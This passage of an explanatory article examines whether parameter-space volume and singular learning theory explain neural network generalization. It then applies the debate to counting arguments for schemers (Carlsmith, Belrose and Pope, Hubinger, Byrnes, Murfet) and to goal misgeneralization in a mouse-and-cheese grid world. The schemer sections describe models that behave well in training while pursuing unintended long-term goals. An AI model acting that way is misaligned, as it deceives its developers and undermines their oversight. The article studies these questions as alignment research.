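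*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result on larger datasets. It uses simulation methods from physics to estimate how much of parameter space has each combination of training loss and test performance. According to the published version (2026), the low-loss states that fill the most volume generally had better test performance than networks trained with SGD. The advantage was larger in narrow networks.

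Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, proposed that the amount of data explains the conflict. They studied networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1, so volume is a count of settings. To estimate the counts, they used a random walk that steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. The walk can reach settings too rare to find by guess and check. The table shows test accuracy for the smallest of their three architectures, which has about 76,000 weights. "Random sampling" means the most common test accuracy among settings that fit all the training images.

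| Training images | MNIST, random sampling | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random sampling | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Gradient descent's lead shrinks from 30 to 13.5 percentage points on MNIST, and from 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows.

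The accuracy gap shrinks partly because both methods get closer to 100%. On MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. With the other two architectures, the ratio also rose on MNIST and fell on Fashion-MNIST. So on MNIST, the two methods converge if measured by the accuracy gap, but not if measured by the error ratio. With 600 images, gradient descent was still ahead by 5 to 14 percentage points in every comparison.

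*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that random sampling can fail where gradient descent succeeds. The task is to recover a matrix from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. The true matrix has low rank, which means that all its rows are combinations of a few patterns. The learner represents the matrix as a product of several weight matrices, much like a network without nonlinear units.

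As this network gets wider, guess and check gets worse until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. The reason is easiest to see with two weight matrices. Each entry of their product is a sum of many independent random terms, and in a very wide network the entries become independent of one another, so measuring some gives no information about the rest. Gradient descent from small initial weights still recovers the matrix, as earlier work had proved. Greater depth instead improves guess and check, which becomes perfect in the limit for linear networks with suitably normalized weights. Skalse's two steps therefore cannot hold for every architecture, even among very simple ones.

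### Measuring the volume around a trained network

Guess and check would take far too long for a language model, but one can estimate the volume around a model that has already been trained. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) moved away from a trained network in random directions and measured how far they could go before its predictions changed by more than a set amount. They used these distances to estimate the volume of the region around the network, weighted by the distribution used to initialize it. Random directions usually miss the long, thin parts of the region, which can make the estimate too small by millions of orders of magnitude, so they sampled the flatter directions more heavily.

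For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, the estimated probability of drawing a network with nearly the same predictions is one in 10^360,000,000, or about 39 bits per parameter. Storing the network takes at most 32 bits per parameter at ordinary precision, so its complexity is lower than this probability would suggest. Either the estimate is still much too small, or Pythia's probability is far below the upper bound.

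Scherlis and Belrose also compared an ordinary image classifier with a "poisoned" one, which they had trained to fit its training data but do badly on other images. By the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts, but it had the larger one for much of training. They call their results broadly consistent with the hypothesis but say that confirming any specific version needs more research. A smaller volume around one bad solution also does not establish how often SGD would end up there, or how many other regions contain similar solutions.

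These volumes are sizes at a fixed tolerance, not estimates of λ. When Scherlis and Belrose tightened the tolerance, the volume shrank at about the rate expected of a regular model, whereas SLT researchers find much lower values of λ in practice. Scherlis and Belrose suggest two possible reasons for the difference. They measured changes in the network's predictions instead of its training loss, and their Gaussian prior limits how much a flat direction can contribute.

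### Does a low λ mean a simple function?

The most concrete link between λ and simplicity is the argument that a spare neuron makes a solution more degenerate. In a smaller case, where the learner is a single tanh unit, a·tanh(bx), with Gaussian noise, we can calculate λ and m exactly. If the true function is zero, the KL divergence near a = b = 0 behaves like a²b², so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. If the true function is a nonzero function of this form, both parameters have to take particular values, so λ = 1 and m = 1. Ignoring constant factors, the volume of parameter settings that cannot be distinguished from the truth with 1,000 samples is about 200 times larger for the zero function.

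The extra volume comes from how networks combine their parameters, since setting either weight to zero switches the unit off. This is a fact about the parameter-function map of neural networks, and Skalse said an explanation must include such facts. But it shows only that λ is lower for functions that need few neurons, not that such functions match real data.

The commenter who raised the upper-bound objection tried to connect λ directly with Kolmogorov complexity. When a network's outputs are real numbers, a random draw almost never hits a function f exactly, so one must replace P(f) with V(t), the volume of parameter settings that produce a function within t of f. Specifying f to that precision takes about −log₂ V(t) bits, which is roughly λ·log₂(1/t) plus a constant. The commenter used similar reasoning to suggest that K(f) is at most a fixed multiple of λ, but was unsure how to count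 the bits.

A fixed multiple is not enough, because the number of bits in the formula depends on the precision t and on the constant, which can be large. The inequality also holds in only one direction. A low λ means that f has a fairly short description if the constant is small, but a simple function can still have a high λ, as the constant function does in the learner with powers. So this argument has the same gap as the bound on P(f).

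Murfet did not expect Kolmogorov complexity and λ to coincide. In the discussion under Skalse's post, he described Kolmogorov complexity as the information needed to specify a program from scratch, and λ as the information needed to refine a parameter setting that is already almost right. He thought the two were related, but that λ involves a search process that Kolmogorov complexity leaves out.

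SLT can therefore favor a longer design if it tolerates errors better. Suppose a model contains a component that fails with probability u, and the right answer requires that it never fail. For small u, the KL divergence is about u. If all values of u between 0 and 1 are equally likely beforehand, V(t) is about t, so λ = 1. Now add a backup, so that the model fails only if both components fail. The divergence becomes u₁u₂, and V(t) is about t + t·ln(1/t). λ is still 1, but m is now 2, and at t = 1/1,000 the volume is about eight times as large. The design with the backup takes longer to describe, yet it has more volume, because one component can be unreliable as long as the other works. It has this extra volume only if the parameter space includes unreliable versions of the components, and a measure of program length ignores those versions.

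Skalse's post argues that SLT is unnecessary if we assume that a low λ goes with simplicity and that the map is biased toward simple functions, because his own two steps already explain generalization. The sampling experiments weaken this argument. With 16 training images, Peleg and Hein's properly initialized networks made about 4% errors and their randomly sampled ones about 17%, so parameter-space volume cannot account for all of the generalization there.

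## What does the dispute imply for arguments about which goals training selects?

Developers can train an AI system in only a limited range of situations, and many different goals would lead to good behavior in all of them. Some arguments about AI risk are attempts to predict which of these goals the system will end up with. A counting argument is based on how many goals of each kind fit the training data, and a basin-volume argument is based on how much of the low-loss parameter space each kind fills. Both depend on assumptions about inductive bias, so the dispute over SLT is relevant to them.

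### Carlsmith's two counting arguments

The best-known example concerns schemers, models that behave well in training as a means to later goals their developers did not intend. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines the case for expecting them. Suppose a model earns reward by collecting gold coins. To do well without scheming, it has to want gold coins, something very closely correlated with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as it wants them over the long term and expects that earning reward now will help it get them later. In this sense, more possible schemers than non-schemers earn high reward. The "strict counting argument" is that SGD will therefore probably select a schemer, absent some further reason to think it won't.

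Carlsmith doubts this inference because it treats SGD as equally likely to pick any individual model. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, the ratio doesn't reliably predict where Bob eats. Carlsmith also gives a made-up example in which there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to cancel the imbalance, and a large training run may have more than a million. But the steps only cancel it if something makes SGD favor non-schemers, since both kinds of model earn high reward. One possible reason SGD would favor them is that scheming takes extra computation.

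Carlsmith finds another version, the "hazy counting argument", more persuasive. The argument is that there seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong explanation of why training would avoid it. He calls this argument unprincipled and informal. He put the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its situation, is somewhat better than humans, and was trained with the standard methods of 2023.

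### The overfitting parody

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) replied with a parody: a network must compute a fairly specific function to generalize, but one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. By this reasoning, more networks overfit than generalize, so SGD should select one that overfits.

Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. With 100 million possible input pairs and 19,999 possible sums, there are 19,999^100,000,000 possible functions. The network trained on 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 functions give the right answer to all of these, and almost none of them are addition. If we pick one at random, each of its answers to the other problems is right with probability 1/19,999, and the chance that more than half of them are right is about one in 10^185,000,000. Real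 networks nevertheless generalize on this task.

The parody shows that we cannot infer what SGD will find from the number of functions alone. It is much weaker evidence that schemers are unlikely. A schemer would also do well on test data from the training distribution, so neural networks' success on such tests is not evidence against scheming.

Belrose and Pope also argue more broadly that counting arguments rely on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to all outcomes when we have no reason to favor any. Its results depend on how we divide up the outcomes. One proposed repair restricts the principle to variables that explain the others. This would save the counting argument for schemers if an AI had a separate slot for its goal, with the rest of the system pursuing whatever goal the slot contained. Belrose and Pope expect no such slot, because machinery that can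 pursue any goal is hard to learn. On their view, an AI learns many context-dependent habits, and a goal is people's summary of the resulting behavior. They reject the hazy argument for the same reasons, and give a parallel hazy argument for overfitting.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had made counting arguments for schemers, replied in the discussion that one should count parameter settings or programs, never functions. He said that many of them implement the same simple function. For example, one can take the shortest program that draws a straight line and add any amount of code that has no effect, and the result still draws that line.

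To see how this changes the addition example, suppose we feed random bits to a computer as a program. A particular program of k bits then has probability 2^(−k), whatever bits follow it. A program that stores its answers in a table needs about 14.3 bits per answer. Each answer outside the training set can take 19,999 values, which multiplies the number of tables by 19,999, but storing it also divides the probability of each table by 19,999, so the two effects cancel. That leaves only the 992 training answers, which take about 14,200 bits to store, so the tables that fit the training data have a total probability of about 2^(−14,200). If a program that really adds takes 1,000 bits (an invented but generous figure), it is more than 2^13,000 times as likely as all of those tables together.

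So a count over programs correctly predicts generalization here. Belrose answered that this kind of prior belongs to Solomonoff induction, an idealized learner that no physical computer can run, and that gradient descent works very differently. She had the same objection to priors over circuits. Hubinger said his criticism did not depend on Solomonoff induction. He said he would be happy to count over the actual parameter space of neural networks, but nobody understood it well enough to do so effectively. Belrose suggested using the Gaussian process that approximates randomly sampled wide networks. Hubinger liked the idea but thought it would be hard to connect such low-level properties to something like deception, and nobody in the exchange carried out the count over parameter space.

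Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argued that counting and simplicity are two views of the same prior. Many strings name a goal, such as "the goal is aardvark" and "the goal is abacus", but only one of them is "the goal is helpfulness". Equivalently, "the goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness", and the random bits that follow it can fill in the goal. If it takes ten bits to name one of 1,024 goals, a program that leaves those bits open is 1,024 times as likely as one that fixes them, which is the same factor we get by counting the goals.

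As in the addition example, the freedom to have any goal does not by itself make schemers likely. A schemer needs no bits to specify its goal, but it does need bits for the machinery that gets from an arbitrary goal to good behavior in training. The argument for schemers works under this prior only if that machinery takes fewer bits than a non-schemer needs to specify the intended goal.

Pope had already argued that it is not. A network that generates images could first generate a llama internally, delete it, and then draw what the user asked for. There are many possible llamas, but few networks do this, because the extra step constrains the parameters more than the choice of llama frees them. Pope thought the same applies to a network that starts from an arbitrary goal and works out why it should do well in training. Hubinger replied that working out how to do well is hard for any model,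 and that reasoning from a long-term goal might be the easiest way to do it. Both claims are about the parameter-function map, and neither Pope nor Hubinger had measurements to support them.

Having a simpler goal may also make a model only slightly simpler overall. Carlsmith points out that a capable model has to represent concepts like honesty anyway, so specifying its goal only takes the extra bits needed to point to the right concept. If the model has 2^50 concepts, an average pointer takes at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, this is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. That is negligible if simplicity matters because it frees parameters for other uses. But if each extra bit halves a model's prior probability, 50 bits reduce it by a factor of about 10^15. We therefore need to know how simplicity affects training before we can call the advantage of a simpler goal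 small.

### How the measure changes the odds

A LessWrong post from May 2026 compares counting arguments to Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random inside the circle. The question has no answer until we specify how to pick the chord. The post argues that questions about a "random" goal likewise have no answer until we specify how to pick the goal.

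A commenter objected that friendly goals would take up a tiny share of almost any space of goals, unless one built the space to favor them. The post's author replied that this is a counting argument about counting arguments. By the same reasoning, very few of the possible animals at least as intelligent as a mouse would have legs, yet evolution produced legs many times. The author still thought counting arguments provide some evidence, but that this evidence is weaker the further the arguments are from how training works.

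An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the measure. Let the volume of a goal be the total prior probability of the parameter settings that pursue it and fit the training data. Suppose 1,000 unintended goals each have a volume of 2^(−30).

- If the intended goal has a volume of 2^(−20), the odds are about even.
- If it has a volume of 2^(−25), the odds are about 31 to 1 against it.
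- If it has a volume of 2^(−15), the odds are about 33 to 1 in its favor.

The count is 1,000 to 1 in every case. The odds also hold only if training finds each goal in proportion to its volume, and the random-sampling experiments showed that SGD does not always do this.

In SLT, the volumes also depend on the amount of data. If all of these goals fit the data perfectly but the intended one has a λ higher by 1/2, the odds against it grow, to leading order, with the square root of n. Even odds at 1,000 samples then become 10 to 1 against it at 100,000. But if the unintended goals have a loss just 0.001 higher, the difference multiplies the odds in favor of the intended goal by e^100 at 100,000 samples. Even rare training examples that distinguish the goals can therefore matter far more than a difference in volume.

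### Degeneracy and the content of goals

*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* does not discuss counting arguments, so applying it to them is an inference. Skalse argued that degeneracy explains generalization only together with facts about the parameter-function map. The same should hold for goals, since we cannot tell from a region's large size or low λ which goal the networks in it have. Degeneracy alone therefore does not establish that misaligned goals fill more volume, or that the widest basins contain the intended goal.

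Consider an invented agent that moves along a line. Its pull toward a coin is a, and its pull to the right is b. In training, the coin is always on the right, so the agent moves right at speed a + b, and the loss is (a + b − 1)². If the coin later appears on the left, the agent goes to the coin when a is larger than b and goes right when b is larger. Let its two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, be uniform between −1 and 1. The share of the low-loss volume that belongs to coin-seekers depends on how the parameters set a and b:

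| Parameterization | Share of coin-seekers |
|---|---|
| a = θ₁, b = θ₂ | 50% |
| a = θ₁, b = θ₂⁵ | 87% |
| a = θ₁⁵, b = θ₂ | 13% |

All three versions can express the same behaviors and train on the same data. In each, the solutions form a smooth curve, so λ is 1/2 everywhere and gives no reason to expect one goal over the other.

Murfet said on AXRP in May 2024 that both sides of the debate about schemers were partly right. Hubinger and others had reasoned about idealized learners and found consequences that would be worrying if they carried over to SGD. Murfet considered this a good reason to do experiments, but he agreed with Belrose and Pope that people may have become too worried because of a poor understanding of inductive bias. He called it "simply wrong" to treat the Bayesian posterior's preference as roughly a preference for short description length. The two roughly agree when the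 loss is a sum of squares, but not in cases like the component with a backup. Murfet added that the worry about schemers might be justified even if this argument for it was not.

He was also more confident about comparing solutions that are close together in parameter space, for example because training could take its next step in either of two ways. Researchers can use the λ and loss of such solutions to make a testable prediction. If the solutions are far apart, as a schemer and an honest model might well be, the outcome depends on the whole path of training, and it is much harder to infer what SGD will do from the posterior.

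### The case that SLT matters for alignment

SLT researchers have their own argument that inductive bias could produce misaligned models. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, consider a simple but misaligned solution and a complex but aligned one that fits the training data better. If Δλ is the difference in λ and ΔL the difference in loss, the posterior prefers the misaligned solution as long as

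n / log n < Δλ / ΔL

This is the same tradeoff that favored region A over region B until about 7,100 samples. Developers could therefore specify exactly the behavior they want and still get a simplified version of it. A counting argument assumes the competing goals fit the data equally well, so more data of the same kind cannot separate them. Under this tradeoff, however, enough data would eventually favor the aligned solution.

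The inequality does not show that the misaligned solution is simpler. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues find it plausible that it is, because human values involve many special cases and subtle distinctions, while a rough heuristic can satisfy them on most training inputs. They also cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues in which the simpler solution was more desirable. Transformers learning linear regression first approached a solution that generalizes, with a low estimated λ, and then converged to one that memorizes, with a higher λ. A bias toward low λ can therefore help or hurt, depending on what the simple solution does.

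A related concern is that a model might keep its abilities but lose its good behavior in new kinds of situations. On AXRP, Murfet suggested that this could happen because patterns that explain a lot of the data, such as arithmetic or planning, may leave deeper traces in a model than the behavior developers add by fine-tuning. He hoped that SLT would eventually measure how robust each structure in a model is, but said that this account did not yet have much support.

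### Measurements of competing goals

The closest thing to a measurement of λ for competing goals comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own actions. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues extended Watanabe's formula to this setting in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026). They replaced the loss with regret, the amount by which a policy's expected reward falls short of the best possible. They trained a network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11×11 grid. The cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest.

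Training often went through three stages. First the mouse moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. Then it headed for the corner, picking up the cheese if it could on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese. Over 25 runs, the estimates of λ for these stages averaged 28, 126 and 329, so going to the corner, the unintended goal, had a much lower λ than going to the cheese. Stopping training during the second stage would have produced a corner-seeking mouse.

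This agrees with the prediction that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. It does not test a counting argument, because the corner-seeking policy earned less reward. The estimates of λ also fell gradually during the last stage, although the policy hardly changed, so the same goal can have different values of λ depending on how the network represents it. Elliott and colleagues also leave unresolved how far SGD departs from the posterior.

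The two goals fit training equally well if the cheese is always in the corner. Agents trained this way went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere, according to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek et al., 2025), the source of the grid. So training favors the corner goal here, but the estimates of λ above come from the mixed setting and do not show whether volume is the reason. No one appears to have published volumes or values of λ for goals that fit training equally well, or for competing goals in a large model.

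Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved that the training objective affects whether an agent can end up with the wrong goal. An agent that nearly maximizes its average reward can still pursue the wrong goal, because it loses little if the goals rarely conflict. For example, if they conflict in one episode in 1,000, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.1% of the possible reward. If developers instead minimize the agent's worst-case regret, an agent with the wrong goal scores badly however rare the conflicts are. They proved that agents that nearly minimize worst-case regret do not pursue the wrong goal, although the training methods they tested did not always find such agents.
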